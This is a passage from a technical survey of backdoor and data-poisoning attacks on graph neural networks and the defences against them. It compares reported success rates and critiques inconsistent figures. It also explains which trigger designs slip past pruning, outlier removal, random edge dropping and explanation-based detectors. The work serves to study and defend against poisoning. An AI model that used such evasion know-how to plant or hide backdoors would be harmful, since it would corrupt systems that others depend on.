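Motif-Backdoor is black-box in the usual sense, but it requires more access to the model than TRAP or CP-GBA. Zheng and colleagues need a surrogate trained on the target's confidence scores to place the triggers in the training data, so a trained target must exist before the poisoning starts. The paper's pseudocode begins with a pre-trained target model and ends by updating it on the poisoned data. These conditions could exist at a company that regularly retrains its model on new submissions, but not when a victim downloads a poisoned dataset and trains a model for the first time.

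Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that querying the target extensively makes the attack easier to notice. They don't compare their surrogate with one trained on the dataset's own labels, so it is unclear whether the queries help. Motif-R, which places the trigger at random, needs only pattern counts and no queries, and its attack success rate averages about eight percentage points lower than the full method's. Some of that gap may come from the full method's ranking of nodes by their number of edges, which doesn't require a model either.

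Xu, Abad and Picek also call their threat model gray-box, but their attacker has much more access than Liu and Li's. The attacker knows the target model's gradients, which GNNExplainer uses, and plants the backdoor by retraining a clean model they are given. Xu, Abad and Picek argue that this is realistic because members of the public may supply the training data. A contributor could submit altered examples, but would not normally see the model's gradients or retrain it. An attacker might get similar explanations from a surrogate model, but the paper includes no test of this.

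Yang and colleagues write that GTA's attacker needs white-box access to the victim's model and full control over it. The attacker has both without breaking in, because in GTA's original scenario the attacker builds the model and a user downloads it. Liu and Li call this model poisoning, as opposed to data poisoning. The attacker doesn't have to alter the user's data but must persuade the user to adopt the model. Someone who can upload a popular pre-trained model may be unable to alter a bank's transaction records, while a bank customer may be able to alter those records but not distribute such a model.

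### What a surrogate can replace

A surrogate gives the attacker a stand-in for the target's architecture, weights and gradients. Differences between the surrogate's architecture and the victim's are often a minor obstacle, as BA-Logic's results on GAT and GIN models showed. Differences in training method can matter much more. In Liu and Li's experiments on PubMed, GTA triggers prepared on a supervised GCN succeeded 88.8% of the time against a supervised GCN, but only 31.5% against the contrastive method GRACE and 21.3% against the prompt-based method GraphPrompt.

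The contrastive result is doubtful. In Liu and Li's full results, GTA has an average success rate of 100% on PubMed across their contrastive models, which include GRACE, and an average that includes 31.5% cannot be 100%. The models' clean accuracy in those results is 20%, compared with 84% without an attack. With three classes, this suggests that the models give nearly every node the same label. If that is the target label, the attack success rate is close to 100% whether or not the models respond to the trigger.

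Random subgraphs have the same pair of figures, so the problem isn't specific to GTA. It also affects the averages across supervised, contrastive and prompt-based victim models. GTA's average on PubMed is 68%, but about 52% without the contrastive models.

An attacker with a surrogate model still needs training data that resembles the victim's, and the ability to alter that data and the later test input. The surrogate also gives only indirect feedback. Xu, Abad and Picek chose their poisoning rate and trigger size because these gave the best results in a tuning phase. An attacker who never sees the victim's model would have to tune an attack on the surrogate and hope that the same settings also work on the victim's model, so published success rates may be higher than such an attacker could expect.

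### Head-to-head results for graph classification

Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of trigger designs for graph classification. They compared Motif-Backdoor with five other attacks on the same data splits, using triggers of at most four nodes and poisoning 10% of the training graphs. The table gives the success rates of four of the six attacks against a GCN.

| Dataset | Random subgraph (%) | Random subgraph at most important nodes (%) | GTA (%) | Motif-Backdoor (%) |
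|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 51.53 | 68.35 | 73.16 | 88.59 |
| AIDS | 49.38 | 55.63 | 93.18 | 96.87 |
| NCI1 | 76.15 | 78.89 | 96.12 | 98.26 |
| DBLP_v1 | 14.29 | 15.50 | 38.03 | 64.57 |

Motif-Backdoor also had the highest success rate with SAGPool and GIN on all four datasets. But its lead over the best competitor exceeded five points in only two of the twelve comparisons, on PROTEINS and DBLP_v1 with a GCN. Its surrogate is also a GCN, so it happened to match the victim's architecture in both cases. GTA used a GCN surrogate too, so the match alone doesn't explain the lead.

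Across all twelve comparisons, GTA averaged 76.4% and Motif-R 76.8%. In this setting, training a generator with a surrogate gave GTA no overall advantage over counting patterns in the data, choosing a suitable one as a fixed trigger and placing it at random.

The comparison may favour Motif-Backdoor, because Zheng and colleagues ran the competing attacks themselves and adapted them to their own setting. Their version of GTA only poisons data, as in the TRAP experiments, and its generator is a three-layer fully connected network instead of the original attention network. The simpler generator might produce weaker triggers.

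The four-node limit doesn't restrict Motif-Backdoor, because motifs in this paper never have more than four nodes, but it does restrict random subgraphs on some datasets. Under Zhang, Jia and colleagues' rule of 20% of the average graph size, random subgraphs would have eight nodes on PROTEINS and six on NCI1. The rule gives four nodes on AIDS and only three on DBLP_v1, so the limit can't explain why random subgraphs did so badly there.

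Several figures in the paper's text don't match its table of results:

- The text gives Motif-Backdoor's success rates on AIDS as 88.26%, 71.35% and 89.08% for GCN, SAGPool and GIN. The table has 96.87%, 65.89% and 99.75%. The figures in the text are almost exactly those for PROTEINS.
- For NCI1 with a GIN, the text gives 99.43% and the table 99.72%. In the table, 99.43 is the model's average confidence in its successful misclassifications.
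- The text gives an overall average of 84.31%, but the table's entries average 84.65%. The paper's headline improvement of 14.73 points over the other attacks fits the lower figure.

These errors are too small to change the ranking. A more serious problem is that the four-node path placed at random beat the full attack against a GCN on DBLP_v1, so even a simple motif trigger may be able to do better than the table shows.

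### How older node attacks score in newer tests

For node classification, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran four older attacks in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, a paper on a defence called PRAETORIAN. The paper is a useful outside check because they had no competing attack to promote and tuned the older ones to be strong before applying any defence. However, they had some interest in strong attacks, which make a successful defence look better.

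The table shows success rates without a defence. The triggers have three nodes, and each result is an average over five runs.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Random subgraph (%) | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) | DPGBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 49.78 | 97.87 | 94.13 | 94.35 |
| PubMed | 40 | 28.57 | 94.45 | 91.78 | 95.24 |
| Flickr | 160 | 90.02 | 100.00 | 99.96 | 91.70 |
| Arxiv | 565 | 47.32 | 93.68 | 99.03 | 92.26 |

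GTA, the oldest of the three attacks with a trained generator, has the highest average success rate at 96.5%, followed by UGBA at 96.2% and DPGBA at 93.4%. The newer designs therefore do not improve on it when there is no defence. UGBA's own paper reports 97% for UGBA on Arxiv and 75% for GTA, but the gap here is only about five points. A likely reason is that more nodes are poisoned here, 565 instead of 160.

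The attacks with trained generators succeed far more often than random subgraphs, which average 54%. All three generators were trained on a surrogate model, so a surrogate seems to help more in node classification than in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The attacker can use an attached trigger to send any feature vector to the victim node, and a surrogate helps find an effective one. The attacker doesn't seem to need control over the victim's training in this setting, since GTA does very well without it.

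GTA's success came with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On Cora, accuracy fell from 83.56% to 75.85%, a loss of 7.7 points. The loss there was 4.4 points for UGBA, 3.0 for DPGBA and almost zero for random subgraphs. Dai and colleagues had reported losses of at most 1.4 points for UGBA. Tuning for strength may have raised the success rate while lowering accuracy, so a ranking by success alone would not reflect the lost accuracy.

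Random subgraphs succeeded 90% of the time on Flickr in Yang, Tang and colleagues' experiments, but never in Dai and colleagues' earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes instead of 80, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap. The triggers' features are a more plausible cause. Attackers can copy these features from real nodes or draw them from a distribution fitted to the data, and some random values could stand out much more than others. In node classification, "random subgraph" therefore refers to a family of attacks whose results vary widely with the features.

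The same paper also reports surprisingly high success for attackers who cannot change labels. With three-node triggers and ten poisoned nodes that truly belong to the target class, UGBA succeeded 94.8% of the time and DPGBA 94.3%, apparently on Cora. These rates are almost the same as with false labels. But in Zhang, Ma and Dai's tests of BA-Logic, clean-label UGBA succeeded only 15% of the time with ten poisoned nodes and 68% with 100.

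Neither paper resolves the conflict, so it is still unclear how much an attacker loses by leaving the labels unchanged. Yang, Tang and colleagues may have tuned their triggers strongly enough to push a node towards the target class even when the model has learned little from the poisoned examples. Trigger size also matters. When they limited the trigger to one node, clean-label DPGBA succeeded only 53.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the ordinary version.

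### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

The reported success rates for GTA on Cora in the table range from 32% to 98%, so a success rate means little without the experimental conditions.

| Results from the paper on | Conditions | GTA's success on Cora (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PRAETORIAN | 10 poisoned nodes, attack tuned for strength | 98 |
| DPGBA | 10 poisoned nodes, three architectures | 92 |
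| UGBA | 10 poisoned nodes, three architectures | 90 |
| EUMC | 100 poisoned nodes, seven target labels | 88 |
| CP-GBA | Supervised, contrastive and prompt-based victims | 50 |
| BA-Logic | 100 poisoned nodes, labels left correct | 32 |

In graph classification, the reported success of the same attack also varies widely between papers. Against a GCN on PROTEINS, GTA succeeded 41% of the time in the TRAP paper, 73% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and 100% in Dong and colleagues' rerun. If each team had published results for only one attack, a reader could easily have mistaken these gaps for differences between designs.

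A larger trigger generally raises the success rate. Yang, Tang and colleagues varied the size of DPGBA's trigger on Cora while keeping the number of poisoned nodes at ten. The success rate rose from 74.8% with one trigger node to 86.2% with two, 92.4% with three and 97.3% with five. Clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 79.3% over the same range. Two attacks tested with different trigger sizes can therefore easily be ranked in the wrong order.

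Triggers with the same number of nodes aren't necessarily comparable. DPGBA learned to attach its three-node trigger to the victim node by one edge on Cora and by three on Arxiv. On PubMed, GTA tended to produce disconnected triggers, so only one of the three nodes affected the victim. In graph classification, a four-node trigger covers about 10% of an average PROTEINS graph but 38% of an average DBLP_v1 graph. Khan and colleagues' results for several triggers showed that replacing edges and attaching new nodes also change the input in different ways.

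Poisoning rates are just as hard to compare because their denominators differ. Xu, Abad and Picek's rate of 10% of the labelled nodes in Cora is about 54 nodes, more than five times UGBA's ten. They also add the altered versions to the training set without removing the clean originals, so altered examples make up about 9% of the combined data. An attacker who alters records in place would leave no correct copy to counteract the trigger.

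Poisoning more nodes can raise an attack's success rate even when it is already high. When Yang, Tang and colleagues tested DPGBA on Cora, they increased the number of poisoned nodes from 10 to 160, and the success rate rose from 92.4% to 98.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.1%.

The rates also depend on which test examples count. If a share $s$ of the test examples already belongs to the target class and the model labels a fraction $q$ of these correctly, then including them changes an attack success rate of $a$ to

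$$sq + (1-s)a.$$

With $s=0.4$, $q=0.9$ and $a=0.5$, the reported rate would be 66% instead of 50%. Yang, Tang and colleagues leave such nodes out, as do Xu, Abad and Picek. Zheng and colleagues give no explicit rule, but they probably leave them out too, because the target class makes up 49% of DBLP_v1 and the 14.29% for random subgraphs would be implausibly low if they were counted.

Small differences in attack success can be noise, even within one paper. Yang, Tang and colleagues report 94.35% for DPGBA on Cora in their main results but 92.44% in their test of trigger sizes, with the same number of trigger nodes and poisoned nodes. A two-point gap between attacks in other papers may also be noise.

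Attack papers also rarely measure how often a clean model would give the target label to the altered inputs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues' controls showed that this rate can be high for random subgraphs, and it is not necessarily lower for learned triggers. Yang, Tang and colleagues provide a partial test with a version of DPGBA optimised against their defence. A model trained on a clean graph was only 66.15% accurate on the poisoned graph, while models trained and tested on clean versions of Cora reached about 83%. The triggers evidently caused errors even in a model that had not been trained on them. But the accuracy figure does not show how many of those errors assigned the target label, so it can't separate the backdoor's effect from the effect the trigger would have on a clean model.

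## Stealth, and what defences detect

Nearly every paper on graph backdoors describes its attack as stealthy or unnoticeable, but the claim can mean four different things:

- **Accuracy:** the backdoored model loses little clean accuracy.
- **Size of the change:** the trigger alters only a small part of the graph.
- **Appearance:** the altered nodes and edges have ordinary features and structure.
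- **Survival:** the attack still works after a defender has tried to remove it.

An attack can be stealthy in one of these ways but not in another. Yang, Tang and colleagues found that random subgraph triggers didn't lower clean accuracy on the Arxiv dataset (66.1%, compared with 65.2% for a model trained on the clean graph). But when they deleted edges between dissimilar nodes before training, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to 0.5%. Clean accuracy is also a weak warning sign because a defender who receives poisoned data has no clean model to compare with.

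SPEAR adds no nodes or edges and changes only about five of an Arxiv paper's 128 features, yet it leaves the paper very different from its neighbours. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* measures this difference using the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, which is at most 1. The table gives the average similarities on Arxiv.

| Attack | Clean nodes | Attacked nodes | Trigger nodes |
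|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SPEAR | 0.81 | 0.09 | None |

UGBA's trigger nodes are almost as similar to their neighbours as real nodes are, which is the purpose of its similarity constraint. DPGBA's trigger nodes resemble real nodes from elsewhere in the graph, but not the nodes around them. Whether a trigger looks ordinary therefore depends on what the defender compares it with. It also depends on the dataset, since SPEAR's victims on Flickr have an average similarity of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for clean nodes.

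A large trigger can be hard to find if the graph already contains similar structures. Zhang, Jia and colleagues searched poisoned graphs for their densest subgraph, using the trigger's known number of nodes. The subgraph they found matched the trigger in only 13% of Bitcoin graphs, 5% of Twitter graphs and 2% of COLLAB graphs. Deleting the edges of these subgraphs did more harm than good. On Twitter, the attack's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.77 and clean accuracy from 0.69 to 0.58. An average Twitter graph has edges between half of its node pairs, so the search probably found mostly genuine groups of friends.

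### A guarantee from random subsampling

Zhang, Jia and colleagues also adapted a certified defence, meaning one with a mathematical guarantee. To classify a graph, the defender samples node pairs at random and deletes every edge that doesn't join a sampled pair. The GNN then predicts a label for the thinned graph. The defender repeats this with new samples, by default 100 in total with 10% of the pairs in each, and takes the most common label.

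The guarantee depends on samples that miss the trigger. If a sample contains none of the pairs that the trigger changed, the GNN receives the same input with or without the trigger, so its vote can't change. If the graph has $s$ node pairs and each sample keeps $z$ of them, the probability that it misses every pair within a trigger of $T$ nodes is

$$q(T) = \binom{s - T(T-1)/2}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}.$$

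The trigger can change at most a share $1-q(T)$ of the votes. If the winning label had a share $p$ without the trigger, it keeps at least $p - (1-q(T))$ with it. The label still has a majority if this exceeds one half, which gives the condition

$$q(T) > 1.5 - p.$$

The largest $T$ that meets this condition is the certified trigger size.

A graph of 63 nodes, about the Twitter average, has 1,953 node pairs, of which each sample keeps 196. A four-node trigger covers 6 pairs, and a sample contains none of them with probability $q(4) = 0.530$. For a five-node trigger, which covers 10 pairs, $q(5) = 0.346$. If the winning label has at least 99% of the votes, certification requires $q$ to exceed 0.51. The defence therefore certifies the label against four-node triggers, which leave it with at least 52% of the votes, but not against five-node triggers, which might leave it with only 34%.

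The default settings certify even less, because the defender must estimate $p$ from a limited number of votes. Zhang, Jia and colleagues use a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. If all 100 votes agree, the bound is $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.933$, so $q$ must exceed 0.567 and the certified size is three nodes. Reaching a bound of 0.99 takes almost 700 unanimous votes. Even $p = 1$ would not certify five nodes, because $q$ would still have to exceed 0.5.

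These figures barely change for larger graphs, because $q(T)$ stays close to $0.9^{T(T-1)/2}$. The default 13-node trigger on Twitter covers 78 node pairs. To certify against it, each sample could keep at most about 16 of the 1,953 pairs, which would give the GNN almost no information about the graph.

The defence guarantees the same label with and without the trigger, but not that the label is correct. The guarantee holds for a backdoored model too, so if the poisoned data causes the model to misclassify a clean graph, the defence can certify the wrong label. It covers only changes to edges between existing nodes, so it doesn't apply when an attacker adds nodes or alters features that don't derive from the edges.

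The defence sometimes helped against triggers far larger than the certified size, although no guarantee applies to them. On Twitter, when the trigger had 20% as many nodes as the average graph, the defence lowered the attack's success rate by 0.39 and clean accuracy by only 0.02. A sample keeps only about six of that trigger's 62 edges, which may be too few to activate the backdoor. When the trigger had 30% as many nodes, the success rate fell by less than 0.01.

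The model must also train on thinned graphs. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues applied the vote to a backdoored model trained on whole graphs, its accuracy was 0.43 and the attack's success rate was 0.97. Training on thinned graphs raised accuracy to 0.69 and cut the success rate to 0.35. The reported fall of 0.39 from 0.82 would leave a success rate of 0.43 rather than 0.35, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

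Randomised smoothing, a related technique that also combines predictions on randomly altered inputs, has done poorly against newer attacks on node classification. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that, with smoothing applied, GTA still had success rates of 39% to 53% and SPEAR 83% to 97%. On Cora, smoothing lowered clean accuracy by five to eight percentage points.

### Pruning edges and removing outliers

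A simpler defence deletes edges between nodes that have little in common. One measure of this is Jaccard similarity, the number of features both nodes have divided by the number at least one has. For example, if the nodes are papers and the features are words, a paper with the words "neural" and "training" and another with "neural", "training" and "protein" have a Jaccard similarity of 2/3.

Zheng and colleagues tested this defence against Motif-Backdoor and found that it reduced the attack's success rate by only 4.17% on average. One reason is that the motifs are interchangeable. Another is probably that Motif-Backdoor rearranges edges among existing nodes. In a molecule, a false bond between two carbon atoms joins nodes with the same features as a real bond does, so comparing node features can't distinguish the false bond from the real one.

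Defenders of node classifiers usually prune edges between nodes whose features have low cosine similarity. They can also remove outliers, the nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs worst. UGBA's constraint is designed to evade pruning, and DPGBA's is designed to evade outlier removal. The papers on the defences CoGBD and PRAETORIAN, both published in May 2026, reran these tests. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over Cora, PubMed, Flickr and Arxiv.

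| Defence | Results from the paper on | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) | DPGBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CoGBD | 97.5 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| None | PRAETORIAN | 96.5 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Pruning | CoGBD | 10.6 | 97.3 | 38.3 |
| Pruning | PRAETORIAN | 33.2 | 96.3 | 91.7 |
| Outlier removal | CoGBD | 24.9 | 5.9 | 97.5 |
| Outlier removal | PRAETORIAN | 48.3 | 27.9 | 92.7 |

Both papers confirm that each attack works against the defence it was designed to withstand. Neither defence stops SPEAR, which had average success rates of 97% under pruning and 88% under outlier removal.

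The papers disagree about how well pruning works against DPGBA, especially on Arxiv, where one reports an attack success rate of 0.2% and the other 90.9%. Ding and colleagues report zero, which supports the lower figure, as does the low similarity between DPGBA's trigger nodes and their neighbours. The results may conflict because Yang, Tang and colleagues prune only the training graph, which leaves the triggers in place at test time. A defender could also prune the test graph before the model labels it.

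Pruning and outlier removal both delete genuine nodes or edges, but estimates of how this affects clean accuracy vary widely. In Yang, Tang and colleagues' tests with GTA on Arxiv, each defence cut clean accuracy from 63% to 39%. For the same attack and dataset, the CoGBD paper reports 66% and 67%, slightly higher than without a defence.

GNNGuard, an older defence, reduces the weight of dissimilar neighbours instead of deleting their edges. It had the lowest average attack success rate (35%) of the four existing defences that Yang, Tang and colleagues tested. Against it, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA succeeded 8% to 28% of the time on Cora and PubMed, but UGBA and DPGBA still succeeded 89% to 98% of the time on Flickr and Arxiv.

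### Explanation methods as detectors

Defenders can look for a trigger with the same explanation methods that attackers use to decide where to put it. The idea is that a trigger has to outweigh the rest of the input, so it should receive a high importance score.

Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, apply this to graph classification. An explanation method first marks the most important edges in a graph. The defender then tests how the predicted label's probability changes without these edges, and how it changes with only these edges. Write $G$ for the graph, $G_{\text{imp}}$ for its important edges, $G_{\text{rest}}$ for the others and $f_y$ for the probability of the predicted label $y$. The two measures are

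$$\text{fidelity} = f_y(G) - f_y(G_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \text{infidelity} = f_y(G) - f_y(G_{\text{imp}}).$$

Suppose a model gives a poisoned graph the target label with probability 0.95. That probability falls to 0.10 without the important edges but stays at 0.93 with only those edges, so fidelity is 0.85 and infidelity is 0.02. The evidence in a clean graph is usually more spread out. The probability of its predicted label might fall from 0.90 to 0.55 without the important edges and to 0.70 with only those edges, giving a fidelity of 0.35 and an infidelity of 0.20.

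Jiang and Li use these differences to define an explainability score. The defender computes it for each graph in a small set known to be clean and takes the highest value as the cut-off. If a new graph's score reaches the cut-off, the defender deletes the graph's important edges and classifies it again. Taking the highest value keeps false alarms low, but a single unusual clean graph can raise the cut-off enough to let triggers through.

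The defender must also decide how many edges to delete. Importance is concentrated on a few edges when the trigger is small and shared among many when it is large. If a trigger makes up 80 of a graph's 100 edges, few of them stand out. Jiang and Li therefore delete more edges when the importance scores are close together and fewer when they vary widely. They report that attack success fell considerably across several datasets and settings.

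Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, developed a version for node classification that needs no clean examples. It checks each node as the model classifies it, using a method called integrated gradients. The defender treats every edge as a number that can rise gradually from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Write $x$ for the list of these numbers when every edge is present, and $F$ for the model's output. The score of edge $i$ is then

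$$\text{score}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

If the output is $F = 0.2 + 0.1x_1 + 0.6x_2$, the two edges have scores of 0.1 and 0.6. The scores add up to 0.7, which is the full rise in output from 0.2 with no edges to 0.9 with both.

E-SAGE deletes the highest-scoring edge if its score exceeds a cut-off, then recalculates the scores and repeats. Recalculating helps when a node has several triggers, because one strong trigger can make the others seem unimportant until the defender removes it. Yuan and colleagues set a higher cut-off for nodes with fewer edges, because losing a genuine edge harms those nodes most. The cut-off is 0.78 for a node with one edge, 0.57 for a node with four and 0.45 for a node with ten. In the example, E-SAGE would delete the edge with a score of 0.6 from a node with four edges but keep it on a node with one.

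Yuan and colleagues tested E-SAGE on three architectures against random subgraphs, GTA and UGBA, but not DPGBA. E-SAGE cut UGBA's average success rate from 80% to 6% on Cora, from 93% to 6% on PubMed and from 98% to 0.1% on Flickr, while pruning by similarity barely changed it. Some of the remaining 6% may not be successful attacks, because the success rate includes test nodes that truly belong to the target class. Without an attack, E-SAGE lowered accuracy on Cora from 82.9% to 77.7% but didn't lower it on PubMed or Flickr.

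### Does a working trigger have to be important?

Jiang and Li argue that the trigger must be the most influential subgraph in a poisoned graph, because the attack depends on it. In one sense this is true by definition. If a model gives the target label with the trigger and another label without it, the trigger as a whole has changed the prediction. But defenders don't know which nodes form the trigger, so they usually test nodes or edges one at a time.

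A redundant trigger can pass a test that removes one node at a time. Suppose a trigger has three nodes, any one of which raises the target label's score by 1, and the other two add nothing further. Removing any single node leaves the score unchanged, so each seems unimportant even though the trigger controls the prediction. If the score instead rises only when all three nodes are present, removing any one of them undoes the whole effect.

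Yang, Tang and colleagues base PRAETORIAN on a theorem about a trigger's total effect. They divide this effect into external influence, the sum of the effects each node would have if added to the clean graph alone, and internal correlation, the remaining effect that comes from combining nodes. They prove that if the total effect has size at least $\Theta$, at least one of these parts has size at least $\Theta/2$, because two parts smaller than $\Theta/2$ could not add up to $\Theta$.

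The theorem does not guarantee that the defence's measurements will find the trigger. PRAETORIAN estimates external influence by masking single nodes, so its estimate can be low when the theoretical value is high, and the reverse. The redundant trigger has an external influence of 3 and an internal correlation of −2, but masking one node at a time reveals no effect. When the trigger needs all three nodes, external influence is 0, although masking any one of them reveals the full effect. Yang, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are approximations, since an exact calculation would require testing every combination of trigger nodes.

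When they used only the masking test in their experiments, DPGBA still succeeded 93% of the time on Arxiv and 88% on PubMed. They attribute this to the redundancy of its fully connected triggers, which keep working when one node is missing.

A trigger can also be important at test time but not in the training data. In a clean-label attack, the model may predict the same label for the poisoned nodes with or without the trigger. This weakens defences that inspect the training graph, such as PRAETORIAN, more than those that examine each input at prediction time, such as E-SAGE. An explanation that scores only edges also can't reveal a trigger that consists of the node's own features.

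### Random edge dropping and its failure against SPEAR

RIGBD, a 2025 defence from the group that designed DPGBA, repeatedly deletes random edges and records how much each node's prediction varies. The prediction for a poisoned node should change whenever the edge to its trigger is deleted, while an ordinary node's should be more stable because several neighbours support the same label. RIGBD then trains the model to be less confident in the target label on the nodes whose predictions vary most.

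If the defender deletes each edge with probability one half, a trigger attached by a single edge is disconnected in half of the trials. A trigger attached by three edges, any one of which is enough to carry its influence, is disconnected in only one trial in eight. The node it is attached to therefore looks more stable and is harder to detect.

SPEAR has no trigger edge to delete, and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that deleting edges around its poisoned nodes changes their predictions no more than it does for clean nodes. Against the RIGBD defence, SPEAR succeeded 62% of the time on Cora, 90% on PubMed, 97% on Arxiv and almost 100% on Flickr. The three subgraph attacks in the same tests succeeded at most 13.3% of the time.

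Yang, Tang and colleagues obtained much worse results for RIGBD, even against subgraph attacks. The table compares the results and adds those for CoGBD and PRAETORIAN. All figures are averages over the four datasets, and clean accuracy is also averaged over the attacks. The attacks in the PRAETORIAN experiments include random subgraphs but not SPEAR.

| Defence | Results from the paper on | GTA (%) | UGBA (%) | DPGBA (%) | SPEAR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
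|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CoGBD | 97.5 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 69.4 |
| None | PRAETORIAN | 96.5 | 96.2 | 93.4 | Not tested | 67.9 |
| RIGBD | CoGBD | 3.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 |
| RIGBD | PRAETORIAN | 68.7 | 47.0 | 79.6 | Not tested | 66.4 |
| CoGBD | CoGBD | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 69.7 |
| PRAETORIAN | PRAETORIAN | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Not tested | 68.8 |

Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD is sensitive to the strength of the attack. When they reduced the number of nodes UGBA poisoned from 40 to 10 and lowered a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, UGBA's success rate under RIGBD rose from 0.4% to 92.4%. The number of poisoned nodes may explain some of the disagreement on Cora and PubMed, where the CoGBD tests poisoned four times as many nodes as the PRAETORIAN tests. But the results also differ on Flickr and Arxiv, where both papers poisoned the same number of nodes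 (160 and 565, respectively). DPGBA's success rate under RIGBD on Flickr was 10% in the CoGBD tests and 86% in the PRAETORIAN tests, and on Arxiv it was 0.02% and 61%.

Each paper proposes its own competitor to RIGBD, so neither tests it independently. Still, in both papers' results, UGBA fails completely under RIGBD on Flickr and Arxiv.

### CoGBD: nodes that don't fit their surroundings

CoGBD extends detection to feature attacks by looking for nodes that don't match their neighbours. It trains a network on the poisoned graph to reconstruct each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. It then calculates an error for each node $i$:

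$$e_i = \|x_i - \bar x_i\|^2 + \alpha\,\|m_i - \bar m_i\|^2 + \beta\,\|x_i - \bar m_i\|^2.$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the node's features and $m_i$ for its neighbours' combined features, a bar marks a reconstruction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term compares the node with its reconstructed neighbourhood. Because most nodes are clean, the network mainly learns what ordinary neighbourhoods look like, so poisoned nodes should have larger reconstruction errors.

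By default, the defender treats the 3% of nodes with the largest errors as suspicious. It cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the model to be less confident in the labels of suspected victims. Weights based on the errors are meant to limit the damage from false alarms, but the paper's formula suppresses nodes with larger errors less, while its explanation implies that they are suppressed more.

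The highest attack success rate under CoGBD was 7.3%, for SPEAR on PubMed. Clean accuracy never fell more than one point below that of the undefended model. On Arxiv, CoGBD flagged every node that GTA and SPEAR had poisoned. It found 86% of DPGBA's victims and 69% of its trigger nodes.

CoGBD reduced the success rate of all three subgraph attacks on Cora to zero, which detection alone can't explain. The attacker poisons 40 nodes and attaches three trigger nodes to each, for a total of 160 poisoned and trigger nodes. The defender can flag at most 3% of the training graph, or about 69 of its roughly 2,290 nodes, including triggers. The later training step must therefore make the model resistant to triggers that the defender hasn't found.

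The theory behind CoGBD is weaker than its results. Its main theorem states that any effective attack makes poisoned nodes less similar to their neighbours, on average, than clean nodes are. This doesn't guarantee that a defender can pick out individual poisoned nodes, since many clean nodes in citation graphs also differ from their neighbours. On Flickr, the average similarity gap for SPEAR was only 0.01, yet CoGBD reduced the attack's success rate to zero, so it must be using information that the average doesn't capture.

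All three error terms seem necessary. DPGBA's success rate on Arxiv was 78% without the neighbourhood term and 79% without the term that compares a node with its neighbourhood. The weights also matter, since DPGBA's success rate on Arxiv was near zero only when $\beta$ was above 2. A defender can measure clean accuracy on trusted examples but not the success rate of an unknown attack, so suitable weights may be harder to find in practice than in an experiment.

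### PRAETORIAN: predictable or influential nodes

PRAETORIAN gives every node two scores. The internal correlation score measures how well an autoencoder predicts a node's masked features from its surroundings. Nodes that are easy to predict get high scores, because the model may have memorised a pattern that recurs across many triggers. The external influence score measures how much the predictions for a node's neighbours change when that node is masked.

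CoGBD uses reconstruction in the opposite way, treating nodes that are hard to reconstruct as suspicious. Both approaches can work because they measure different things. A trigger node's features may differ from its neighbours' features and still be predictable from them if the same combination occurs in hundreds of triggers.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the graph's edges, so that trigger nodes raise the scores of the labelled nodes they influence. It then sorts the labelled nodes by score and looks for a large gap. In a list such as 9.1, 8.8, 8.5, 2.1, 2.0, the cut-off would fall after the third value. If the scores don't form two separate groups, PRAETORIAN flags nothing, which should prevent false alarms on clean graphs. If the scores do separate, it searches for trigger nodes around the suspected victims, which are the nodes above the cut-off.

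PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%, with a maximum of 3.7%, across four attacks (random subgraphs, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA) on four datasets. It found 95% of the poisoned victims and 91% of the trigger nodes, and fewer than 2% of the nodes it flagged were false alarms. Average clean accuracy was 68.8%, only 0.6 points below that of models trained on clean graphs. The loss was 6.7 points with GTA on Cora, although the attack alone had caused a larger one.

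Neither internal correlation nor external influence is enough alone. When the defence used only internal correlation, GTA still succeeded 96% of the time on Arxiv. Yang, Tang and colleagues explain that this score works only when a trigger has several connected nodes, and some attacks effectively use just one. External influence alone worked well against GTA but missed DPGBA's redundant triggers.

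Finding the poisoned nodes is not enough to stop the attack. When Yang, Tang and colleagues deleted the nodes PRAETORIAN had found and trained a new model normally, the average attack success rate was still 66%. They attribute this to effects that remain after the deletion. The full defence also trains the model not to give the detected nodes the target label, and this step accounts for most of the defence's success.

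The 66% figure also suggests that many triggers work on models without a backdoor, which deleting poisoned training data cannot prevent. In six of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, PRAETORIAN found every victim and every trigger node, so deleting them should have left no poisoned data. If the attacks had always failed in those six, the overall average could not have exceeded 62.5%, even with complete success in the other ten. If retraining never made an attack stronger than it was without a defence, the average across the six must have been at least 44%. These calculations assume that the reported average covers the same 16 combinations.

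### Attacks adapted to PRAETORIAN

Yang, Tang and colleagues tested nine attacks, but the average of 0.55% covers only the four standard ones. The other five are variants designed to evade the defence.

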